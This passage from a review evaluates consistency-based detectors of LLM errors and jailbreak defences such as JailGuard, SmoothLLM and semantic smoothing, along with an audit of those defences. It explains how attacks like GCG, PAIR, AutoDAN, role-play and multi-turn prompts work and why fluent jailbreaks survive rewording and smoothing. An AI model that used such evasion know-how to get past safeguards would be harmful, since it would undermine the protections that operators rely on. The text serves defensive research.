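| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

C3 scores highest on every benchmark, but it beats resampling by only 0.015 to 0.079. The task matters much more than the method. A right answer looks more stable than a wrong one 92% of the time on arithmetic, but only 60% on high-school statistics. All three methods do better than asking the model how confident it is, which scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

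The two lowest rows are the two multiple-choice tests. The format may partly explain this, because a guessing model has only four or five options, so its wrong answers coincide more often. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for the statistics questions, many of which the models answered consistently but wrongly. They call such questions "biased" and suspect that the models share misconceptions picked up in training.

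The paraphrase check does worse than plain resampling on all six benchmarks, whereas in the forecasting results, rewording exposed far more contradictions than repetition did. The results can differ because the two studies measured different things. Rewording can produce more disagreement overall and still predict errors poorly if it also makes correct answers vary. Wu and colleagues attribute the paraphrase check's weaker results to shifts in meaning, which Fluri and colleagues tried to avoid by checking their paraphrases by hand.

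The score can also be a poor estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, even if it ranks answers well. On SimpleQA, which is very hard for most of the models, the average gap between the resampling score and the actual accuracy was 0.39, so an operator who read 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right would have been badly misled. The gap for C3 was 0.17.

Newer models also tend to give more stable answers to the high-school statistics questions, as measured by C3 scores across 26 models ordered by release date. Wu and colleagues interpret this trend as growing credibility. However, stability predicts correctness least well on this benchmark, so part of the rise could be models settling on the same mistakes.

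### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing answers can't expose a wrong answer that never changes, which Tan and colleagues call a self-consistent error. To find these errors, they take the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then draw 15 random samples. If the answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. This definition covers only mistakes that the model makes almost every time. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, all 15 samples will agree on it only 3.5% of the time, and even at 95% they will do so less than half the time.

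The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the number of errors that varied between samples fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but resampling could not detect a growing share of them. For example, if a small model made 300 varying errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model made 100 of each, the undetectable share would rise from a quarter to a half. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may differ in the much stronger models released since.

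To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of each kind of error and mixed each kind with the same number of correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
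| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on the stubborn mistakes partly by definition. If all samples of a wrong answer agree, its entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, presumably because the detector drew fresh samples. Correct answers sometimes vary, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5 and makes the stubborn mistakes look more trustworthy than the average correct answer.

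The other detectors also got worse, which is more surprising because none of them compares samples. The best of the single-model methods was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct from the numbers the model computes internally. Its score still fell by between 0.06 and 0.14 on self-consistent errors when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Consistently wrong answers seem to be hard to tell from consistently right ones, even with access to those internal numbers.

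Another model may not share the mistake. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1-70B to make the same error every time. Some of that difference must come from the larger model simply knowing more. Tan and colleagues used the observation to build a cross-model probe. They pass the question and the first model's answer to a second model, train a separate probe on the second model's activations, and combine the two scores:

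error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second

The weight λ was chosen on held-out questions. On self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1-70B as the second model raised this to 0.879, with a λ of 0.85, which put most of the weight on the second model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which drops the first model's probe. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little, raising the AUROC to between 0.836 and 0.845.

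The cross-model probe takes less compute than drawing ten or more samples from the first model, because it needs only one pass through the second. But it requires labelled training data and access to the second model's activations, and consistency checks are attractive because they need neither.

Wu and colleagues also found that C3 generally got better at separating right from wrong answers as the Llama and Mistral models grew. This can be consistent with the growing share of self-consistent errors, because AUROC also depends on the correct answers. If those become steadier with size, the errors that do vary are easier to tell apart from them. A neutral sentence may also change some wrong answers that stay the same when the question is simply repeated. Neither study tested the other's method on its own questions, so it is still unclear how much C3 helps with self-consistent errors.

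One would expect such errors to cluster around common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular false beliefs. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models, the smallest being the original GPT-2. Another output-based measure, the probability Qwen2-7B assigned to its answer being true, reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets of more ordinary questions, but no more than 0.64 on TruthfulQA.

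The test may have put semantic entropy at an unusual disadvantage. TruthfulQA supplies right and wrong answers to each question, and Cho and colleagues scored those instead of answers the models wrote. In its standard form, semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the question, so it would give both answers the same score. Still, the low figure fits the results on self-consistent errors, since a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will mostly repeat it when asked again.

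### Easy questions and false alarms

Consistency checks can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model that knows how to answer a question occasionally gets it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeats and variants.

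Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a family counts only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of its four questions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is 86%, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families.

The 86% measures how often the model was correct, so the remaining 14% cannot be read as the rate at which a consistency check would raise false alarms on easy questions. The variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so their correct answers may differ. A model can also fail a family by giving the same wrong answer to one question every time, which resampling would not flag. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong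 at least once, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only service would probably have fewer errors.

Even a much lower rate would be a problem for an operator looking for attacks, because attacks are rare. If one query in a thousand is an attack and the model contradicts itself on 1% of the harmless ones, only 9% of the queries flagged by a check for contradictions will be attacks, even if the check catches every attack.

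The operator could require more disagreement before raising an alarm. That would avoid false alarms when a model errs once in ten tries, but it would also miss an attack that works nine times in ten, because the two patterns of answers have the same entropy. Setting a different threshold for each kind of task may be more useful. If most honest disagreements come from a few recognisable kinds, such as counting objects in a picture, the operator could measure the normal rate of disagreement for each and set its threshold accordingly. A disagreement about the number of steaming mugs would then count for less than one about whether to send an email.

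## Detection tests on collections of known jailbreaks

Jailbreak detectors mainly check for refusals, not for the uncertainty that reveals many honest mistakes. An attacker starts with a request that the model refuses and changes it until the model answers. If the answer depends on the exact wording, a small change to the prompt should make the model refuse again. The model had no reason to refuse a harmless prompt in the first place, so it should keep answering in much the same way after a small change.

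Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, give a reason to expect jailbreak prompts to be fragile. Attackers usually need many rounds of revision to find a prompt that works, which suggests that working prompts are scattered thinly among failed ones. However, working prompts can be rare without being fragile. A search might take a long time to reach a large region of working prompts, where small changes would not stop a prompt from working. A role-play template that people reuse for many different requests, for example, keeps working when the request changes.

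Researchers usually test the idea by collecting prompts that have already jailbroken a model, mixing them with harmless prompts, and counting how many of each the detector flags.

### JailGuard

JailGuard is an early detector of this kind and still the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues first described it in 2023 and tested it on GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, a small model that also accepts images. They wrote 18 procedures for altering a prompt, ten for images (such as rotating or blurring them) and eight for text. The table shows how well each text procedure performed with eight altered copies per prompt. The shares of harmless prompts flagged were calculated from the published precision and recall.

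| Alteration | What it does | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Overwrites a few characters with a mask marker | 78% | 17% |
| Random insertion | Inserts the marker in a few places | 70% | 11% |
| Random deletion | Deletes a few characters | 75% | 13% |
| Punctuation insertion | Adds stray punctuation | 66% | 8% |
| Synonym replacement | Swaps some words for synonyms | 79% | 28% |
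| Translation | Translates the prompt into a random language and back | 83% | 21% |
| Targeted replacement | Replaces characters mainly in repetitive sentences | 84% | 19% |
| Targeted insertion | Inserts the marker mainly in repetitive sentences | 79% | 12% |
| Default mix | Uses punctuation insertion, targeted insertion and translation | 86% | 14% |

Synonyms and translation catch many attacks, but they also raise the most false alarms, because rewording can change what a harmless prompt means.

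Role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat a character's name and rules, and JailGuard's two targeted procedures exploit this repetition. They count how often each word occurs in the prompt, then score each sentence by summing the counts of its words. In the three highest-scoring sentences, they alter characters at a rate of 2.5% instead of the usual 0.5%. The default mix uses targeted insertion for about half of the copies and splits the rest between punctuation and translation.

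The model answers all eight copies, and JailGuard computes the divergence between every pair of answers with the formula given earlier. To see how sensitive the score is, suppose there are only four copies and three answers are identical. If the fourth has a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the largest divergence is 0.019, just under the threshold of 0.02, and the prompt passes. If the similarity drops to 0.7, the divergence rises to 0.050 and JailGuard flags the prompt. It also flags any prompt if the model refuses every copy.

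The text collection contained 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts from public instruction datasets. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks and half were prompt injections, so the overall figures cover both. To enter the collection, a jailbreak had to get the top score on a five-point scale of harmful compliance and then pass a manual check by two researchers. Of 300 prompts made with a technique that nests stories inside stories, only two qualified.

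JailGuard caught 86.1% of the text attacks and flagged 13.8% of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy was also 86.1%, compared with 60% for a detector that called every prompt harmless. On images, it caught 88% of attacks and flagged about 21% of harmless inputs.

SmoothLLM was the most accurate of the rival methods. Zhang and colleagues used it as a detector by looking for refusal phrases in its output. It caught 45% of the text attacks and flagged about 6% of the harmless prompts, so JailGuard detects more attacks but raises more than twice as many false alarms. One reason is that SmoothLLM takes a majority vote, whereas JailGuard can raise an alarm over a single odd answer. Suppose an attack has a 0.9 probability of still working after each alteration, independently of the others. It will fail on at least one of eight altered copies 57% of the time, but on at least half of them only 0.5%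 of the time.

The other reason is that a prompt injection can fail without the model refusing. If an injected instruction stops working, the model does what the user asked. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's alterations but replaced the divergence score with a vote based on refusal phrases, the share of attacks caught fell from 86% to 42%. Comparing the content of the answers is therefore useful for detecting injections, even if looking for refusals is enough to catch many jailbreaks.

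The same sensitivity explains many of the false alarms, which often come from open-ended requests, such as one to suggest names for a chat group. A question about which pole Antarctica is at could also trigger an alarm, because one copy led to a correct answer with very different wording. Using more copies increases false alarms, because one divergent pair is enough to trigger an alarm, and eight answers form 28 pairs while 32 form 496. In a smaller test with 1,000 text prompts, going from two copies to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%, but accuracy generally peaked between six and 14 copies and then fell as false alarms increased.

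These results probably overstate the detector's performance somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues used 70% of the collection to choose the threshold and the mix of alterations, then reported results for the whole collection. They warn that the detector may not perform as well on new attacks, and advise users to tune the settings for their own model.

### SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing

Smoothing defences rely on the same hypothesis. SmoothLLM can replace scattered characters, insert new ones or overwrite one continuous block. Robey and colleagues designed it to counter suffix attacks.

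Without a defense, GCG, the best-known suffix attack, succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Using more than six copies of the prompt, with characters swapped in each, cut both rates to below 1%. Even two copies with 10% of the characters swapped cut them to 13.9% and 3.1%.

SmoothLLM was less reliable against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose until the jailbreak succeeds. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. The weaker results would make sense if fluent attacks depend less on particular characters, but that doesn't explain the difference between models.

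The defense made answers to ordinary questions worse. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters altered, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that returns the answer to the original prompt if the vote does not indicate a jailbreak. This variant did as well as the undefended model on an instruction-following test, and it protected against GCG and PAIR about as well as the original version.

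Heavy alteration can also distort the measurement. With 20% of the characters changed, the model often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words. Judges that check only for stock refusal phrases can count this reply as a successful jailbreak.

Semantic smoothing is meant to avoid this damage by rewriting the prompt while keeping its meaning. Ji and colleagues used seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting. The model itself does the rewriting, and a small trained network chooses which kind to use. The network learned to choose summarising or reformatting for suspicious prompts and lighter changes for harmless ones. A summary can drop the fictional setting that made a role-play attack work.

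Ji and colleagues tested both defences on 50 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which automatically refines handwritten jailbreaks. The attack columns give success rates, and the last column gives the share of answers to ordinary requests that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's.

| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
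| Vicuna-13B | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| | SmoothLLM (character swaps) | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| | Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 92% | 86% | 76% | 90.4% |
| | SmoothLLM (character swaps) | 0% | 36% | 10% | 67.9% |
| | Semantic smoothing | 0% | 24% | 0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | Not tested | 92% | 58% | 92.7% |
| | SmoothLLM (character swaps) | Not tested | 60% | 8% | 77.6% |
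| | Semantic smoothing | Not tested | 28% | 0% | 90.3% |

Semantic smoothing is clearly better on the fluent attacks and harms performance less, though Llama 2's score for following instructions still fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. Ji and colleagues trained the network on GCG and PAIR prompts, so AutoDAN is the only attack in the test that it wasn't trained on. With 50 requests, a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

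The GPT-3.5 results for PAIR are harder to reconcile. SmoothLLM cut the success rate 29-fold in the first study, but only from 92% to 60% in the second. The two studies used different sets of harmful requests, and their set-ups may differ in other ways. The measured reduction in attack success therefore depends at least as much on the particular collection of prompts as on the defence.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

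More recent detectors also assume that a jailbreak leaves a detectable trace, but they look for it in different places. *Re-Triggering Safeguards*, from May 2026, stays closest to the original hypothesis. Its method changes the embedding of the last token, the list of numbers that represents that piece of text inside the model, without changing the text itself. If one of these changes makes the model refuse, the detector labels the prompt a jailbreak.

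Lin and colleagues first searched exhaustively, testing disturbance strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05. For every jailbreak, they found a disturbance that restored the refusal, but they found none that made the model refuse a harmless prompt. The strengths that worked were scattered among strengths that changed nothing, and those above about 20 often produced gibberish. So even when some small changes would stop a jailbreak, it can survive most of the ones a detector tries.

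An exhaustive search would take about 1,200 runs for each prompt, so the practical version first moves the embedding towards a few points that often restored refusals in the earlier searches. If that fails, it tries random disturbances until it reaches a fixed limit. The researchers tested it on Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of attack. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, whose internals are not public, they found disturbances on an open model and converted them into replacement words.

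*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) looks for refusals in the output. It first compared ten answers to altered versions of each prompt. An ordinary similarity score hardly separated successful attacks from failed ones, because "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" share most of their words. NegBLEURT, a score trained to detect negation, separated them better, but the two groups still overlapped.

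Their final detector therefore compares a single answer with about 50 typical refusals. It extracts the sentence that most resembles a refusal or apology, or the first sentence if none does, and measures that sentence's similarity to the typical refusals. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then finds the item that random splits of the data separate most easily from the rest. If that item is the model's answer, the detector reports a successful jailbreak.

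On 161 harmful prompts, the detector caught every successful attack on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B but wrongly flagged about 20% and 17% of the failed ones, so its accuracy was 89% and 90%. The test included no harmless prompts. This is a serious gap because a helpful answer to an ordinary question doesn't look like a refusal either, so the method would probably flag it. The method is better suited to testers who already know the prompts are harmful and want to count how many worked.

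SENTRY makes no comparison at all. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, measure how uncertain the model is about the first ten tokens of one answer. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, the score is

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ add up to one and are larger for tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence more. On Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts and 0.44 for jailbreaks, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 86% and 64%. If jailbreaks really make the opening of an answer this uncertain, resampling should also produce more varied openings. But Vicuna showed the reverse, with 0.19 for harmless prompts and 0.16 for jailbreaks.

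The difference may also come from the strange formatting of the attacks. The attack tool, h4rm3l, wraps a harmful request in extra instructions or mixes in unrelated words, and Rubenbauer and colleagues did not wrap the harmless prompts in the same way. They set the threshold so that the detector flags about a quarter of harmless prompts. On a larger set of 600 prompts, the F1 score for jailbreaks, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, ranged from 0.35 on Falcon3 to 0.82 on Llama 3.1. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, did worse than the detector on every model in that set, but it judged only the same ten tokens and normally needs more text.

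Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MirrorShield*, compare a prompt with "mirrors", harmless prompts of similar length and grammar. Their measure is attention entropy, which is high when the model spreads its attention over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. If H is the attention entropy, the score is

ratio = |H(mirror 1) − H(mirror 2)| / |H(prompt) − H(mirror 1)|

Suppose the two mirrors differ by 0.10. If the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.11, the ratio is 0.91 and the prompt looks harmless. If the prompt differs by 0.25, the ratio is 0.40 and the detector treats the prompt as risky. It then simplifies the prompt and queries the model again until the ratio rises above the threshold.

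Averaged over ten attacks, this lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. Used only as a detector on 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks, it labelled 97% correctly at a threshold of 0.80. The false positive rate was between 0% and 6%, depending on how many of the six errors were harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduced accuracy to 75%, so an operator would have to choose the threshold carefully.

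*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tries to detect jailbreaks by having a language model extract a structured summary of a prompt, then reconstruct the prompt from the summary alone. A comparison step looks for missing or distorted content. The idea is that a jailbreak often scatters its harmful goal across a story or a piece of code, and the summary will leave out some of the pieces. A separate check judges directly whether the original prompt is harmful.

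With Qwen2.5-72B running the defence, the two checks together reduced attack success from 29.3% to 10.0% on a general jailbreak benchmark and from 15.2% to 0.1% on attacks disguised as code. The false positive rates were 2.2% on ordinary instructions and 1.6% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Yin and colleagues found similar results with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Detector | What it compares | Models | Attacks | Main result | Harmless prompts flagged |
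|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Answers to altered copies | GPT-3.5, MiniGPT-4 | 12 types in text, 3 in images | Caught 86% of text attacks | 14% of text prompts |
| NegBLEURT Forest | One answer with typical refusals | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 161 harmful prompts | Caught every success | Not tested |
| SENTRY | Nothing; it measures uncertainty in one answer | Seven open models in the larger test | h4rm3l prompts | F1 of 0.35 to 0.82 | About 25%, by design |
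| MirrorShield | Attention on a prompt and on harmless mirrors | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-13B, Mistral 7B | 10 types | Cut average success to between 0.6% and 3.6% | 0% to 6% |
| DoubtProbe | A request with its reconstruction | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B | General and code-based jailbreaks | Cut average success from 23.7% to 3.3% (Qwen) | 1.6% to 2.2% (Qwen) |
| Re-Triggering Safeguards | Answers with and without disturbed embeddings | Three open models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 | 5 types | Exhaustive search restored every refusal | None in the exhaustive search |

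Readers can't use the results in the table to rank the detectors, because the studies used different attacks, models and measures. JailGuard and DoubtProbe come closest to reporting what an operator needs, because they give both an error rate for harmless prompts and a result for attacks. Only JailGuard and the embedding method directly test whether a small change to the input alters the model's answer. NegBLEURT Forest and SENTRY could work even if small changes to a jailbreak prompt never altered the answer.

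### What a collection of old attacks can show

Tests like these can show that a detector distinguishes known attacks from a particular set of harmless prompts. This is useful because many attackers copy published methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector would catch a new attack, especially one written in fluent language rather than tuned word by word by a program. JailGuard missed some attacks that asked for milder harmful content in the form of a story. The model answered every altered copy as it would an ordinary request, so altering the prompt did not bring back a refusal.

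A second study suggests that JailGuard's results can transfer poorly to other models and attack collections. Sleem and colleagues tested it on their own collection, and it caught 8% of successful attacks on Llama 2 and 42% on Gemma 2. Zhang and colleagues had reported 86% on GPT-3.5.

The gap may have arisen because JailGuard's rule about unanimous refusals was inactive. In the Llama 2 test, JailGuard flagged only about nine of the 161 prompts, although 87 of the attacks had failed. With the rule active, it should have flagged many of those failures. Without it, JailGuard would also miss the most fragile attacks, because their altered copies all produce similar refusals. Sleem and colleagues say that missing details and unclear thresholds make JailGuard hard to reproduce. The low figures therefore don't prove that the attacks were stable. An audit from August 2026 tests their stability more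 directly.

The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. A model is very unlikely to refuse an ordinary request for a recipe, so such a request is a weak test of a detector that looks for refusals. A better test is a request that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The model may answer one version of this request and refuse another, and JailGuard treats that pattern as an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts easily cause false alarms. Their harmless set included some sensitive words, but they drew it from general instruction data and did not design it around hard cases.

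Two of the recent studies used hard cases. SENTRY's larger test included 200 safe prompts from XSTest, which researchers built to expose needless refusals. DoubtProbe's test included OR-Bench, where its false positive rate was 1.6%, the most encouraging in this group. MirrorShield's tests of answer quality used ordinary questions. Lin and colleagues measured false alarms on 541 instructions that mostly test formatting, such as writing a film review without capital letters. Borderline requests would be a particularly important test for their detector because it keeps searching until it finds a refusal or reaches its search limit.

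If one query in a thousand were an attack, only about one in 160 of JailGuard's alarms would be real. DoubtProbe averaged 1.9% false positives across its two harmless sets, so about one in 20 of its alarms would be real even if it caught every attack.

Most of the harmless sets are also too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough for an operator to accept. A detector would have to process about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that it flags fewer than one in a thousand. JailGuard's set of 6,000 was large enough, but JailGuard flagged about 830 of them. MirrorShield was tested on only 100 harmless prompts, so even a result with no false alarms could not have ruled out a false positive rate of nearly 3%.

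## Audits of the assumption that jailbreaks are unstable

A detector can do well on a collection of known attacks even if its designers are wrong about why those attacks fail. An audit tests their assumption directly. Before running a defence, the auditor writes down what must be true of an attack for the defence to work, and predicts the results if that were false. SmoothLLM, for example, assumes that changing some of a prompt's characters stops the attack. If that is false, the altered copies will behave like the original prompt, and the attack success rate will stay about the same however many copies the defence uses.

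Pratap and colleagues published an audit of this kind in August 2026. They fixed their predictions before looking at the data, then tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their 100 jailbreak prompts came from the researchers and from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. All were fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, with no machine-tuned suffixes.

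### Five defences against single prompts

Of the audit's 13,800 records, 6,000 come from a separate test on longer conversations. The table shows the attack success rate for single prompts. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words in each of seven copies of the prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a majority vote over the restored copies. The perplexity filter checks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

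| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% | 20% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
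| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% | 10.66% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

No defence protected both vulnerable models well. The average attack success rate was slightly higher with SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing than with no defence, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the conversations are independent, the 95% range for SmoothLLM's effect runs from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about six. Even that two-point fall would mean only about a sixth fewer successful attacks.

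The most striking figure is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambling characters preserves the meaning of the request but makes the text look less like the examples the model learned to refuse. A model that barely refuses the original prompt might then answer the scrambled version. If so, more scrambling should make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

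Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM could also be chance. A difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect, and the researchers made 30 such comparisons without adjusting for their number. The attack success rate was higher than with no defence in 11 of the 30, including five under Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter. Those two defences are designed only to block a prompt or let it through, so neither should make a model more vulnerable. Yet DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check. Random variation between runs, errors by the judge or implementation details must explain that increase, and they could explain much of Phi-4's too.

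Self-denoised smoothing gave the clearest improvement on Granite, where it halved the jailbreak success rate. That drop is very unlikely to be chance, but on Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36% with the same defence, and 43 of its 600 runs ended in errors.

### Why rewording leaves a fluent attack intact

A jailbreak written in ordinary language can survive changes to its wording. Suppose a company tells its model never to reveal its chocolate cake recipe, and a user asks for a story in which a grandmother teaches the recipe to a child. If a defence changes a tenth of the letters, the model can probably still read the request. If it paraphrases the prompt, the grandmother may become a granny and the story a tale, but the new version still asks for the recipe inside a piece of fiction. A good paraphrase has to preserve the request, or it would ruin harmless prompts too. A machine-tuned suffix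 has no ordinary meaning to preserve, so a paraphrase will usually drop or scramble it.

Filling in hidden words has the same problem as paraphrasing. When 70% of a role-play prompt is still visible, a model can often guess the rest, so the most natural way to fill in the missing words also restores the attack.

Some rewrites should still work, such as a summary that drops the grandmother story and leaves only the plain request for the recipe. Pratap and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of semantic smoothing, because the configuration they list has only seven meaning-preserving copies and does not mention the trained network that picks such rewrites for suspicious prompts.

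In their tests of semantic smoothing, the rewritten copies of a prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken. In their tests of Erase-and-Check, deleting an average of 40, 118 or 198 tokens from the end of each prompt gave the same attack success rate, 13.16%. In all 1,800 records, every shortened version of a prompt received the same verdict. A check that looks for disagreement between altered copies would therefore rarely flag such prompts, although some of this agreement must come from models that refused everything.

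### How far the audit's results reach

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Attack success rates on these models could only stay at zero or rise, which pushes the average change upwards. That leaves only the 80 attacks that succeeded against Phi-4 and Granite to test whether altering a prompt undoes a jailbreak.

The success rates do not show what happened to each of those 80 attacks. Granite's fall from 56% to 49% under SmoothLLM could mean that seven attacks stopped working, or that 20 stopped and 13 others started. In the second case, many jailbreaks would be unstable even though the total fell by only seven.

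The audit also has no positive control. If the researchers had run machine-tuned suffixes through the same software and SmoothLLM had stopped them, readers could be confident that the defence was working. Without that test, readers can't tell whether the flat results come from a faulty implementation or a false assumption.

An attack that succeeds on six of seven copies gets past the majority vote of the three smoothing defences but might still trigger a more sensitive detector such as JailGuard. Pratap and colleagues report a pattern of all-or-nothing votes, which suggests that split votes were uncommon, but they don't say how many prompts produced one.

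The longer conversations would have been a better source of successful attacks. When the attacker spread a request over four turns, 42.1% of conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all six models were affected. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its four-turn conversations. But the only defence tested on these conversations was a monitor that adds up signs of harm turn by turn and does not compare answers. It flagged 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations.

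An automated judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset. The audit didn't measure false alarms on harmless prompts. The poor results are more worrying because the attackers didn't know which defence they faced, and a determined attacker could adapt.

### Uniform refusals and *The Consistency Confound*

*The Consistency Confound* (2025) reports an even worse result for resampling. The researchers tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, on two collections of harmful prompts. Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the prompts. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model gave nearly uniform answers, mostly stock refusals.

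AI agents did most of the work on the paper, including the design, experiments and writing, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The agents set out to show that semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks. When it failed, they changed the project to explain why. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper after reviews by three language models and one human, and its code passed the organisers' audit.

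Uniform refusals register as steady on this detector, just as uniform correct answers do. Safety training tends to make refusals more predictable, so the detector has less instability to pick up in a well-trained model.

Whether a uniform refusal should count as a miss depends on the operator's goal. The paper's original plan was to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a harmful prompt that raised no alarm was an error even if the model refused it. That suits an operator who wants to find people attempting attacks. But an operator who wants to find manipulated outputs has no reason to flag a refusal, because the model has done what its developers wanted.

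Given the published ranges, the detector could be either fairly good or nearly useless at finding the harmful prompts that the model did not uniformly refuse. Suppose there are 100 harmful prompts and every uniform answer is a refusal. At one extreme, the detector misses 85 prompts, and the model uniformly refused about 82 of those, so the detector catches 15 of the remaining 18. At the other extreme, it misses 98, and the model uniformly refused about 72 of those, so the detector catches only two of the remaining 28. Some of those remaining prompts may not have produced a harmful answer either.

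Rubenbauer and colleagues avoid part of this confusion by separating harmless requests, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests with a jailbreak added. They expected models to refuse plain harmful requests confidently, because they are trained to, and to be uncertain only when a jailbreak works against that training. If they are right, the uniform refusals in *The Consistency Confound* are to be expected.

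How the detector grouped answers may also have contributed to the misses. The agents used a variant of semantic entropy that compares the answers' embeddings instead of testing whether the answers entail each other. Sleem and colleagues found that ordinary similarity scores can be poor at telling "I can help" from "I cannot help". If a refusal and a harmful answer land in the same group, the detector misses a real disagreement. The paper reports that results changed sharply with the settings, and a reviewer criticised the narrow choice of embeddings. The paper covers only the Llama and Qwen model families, so its figures apply to this variant on those models and not to resampling in general.

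### How steady refusals are

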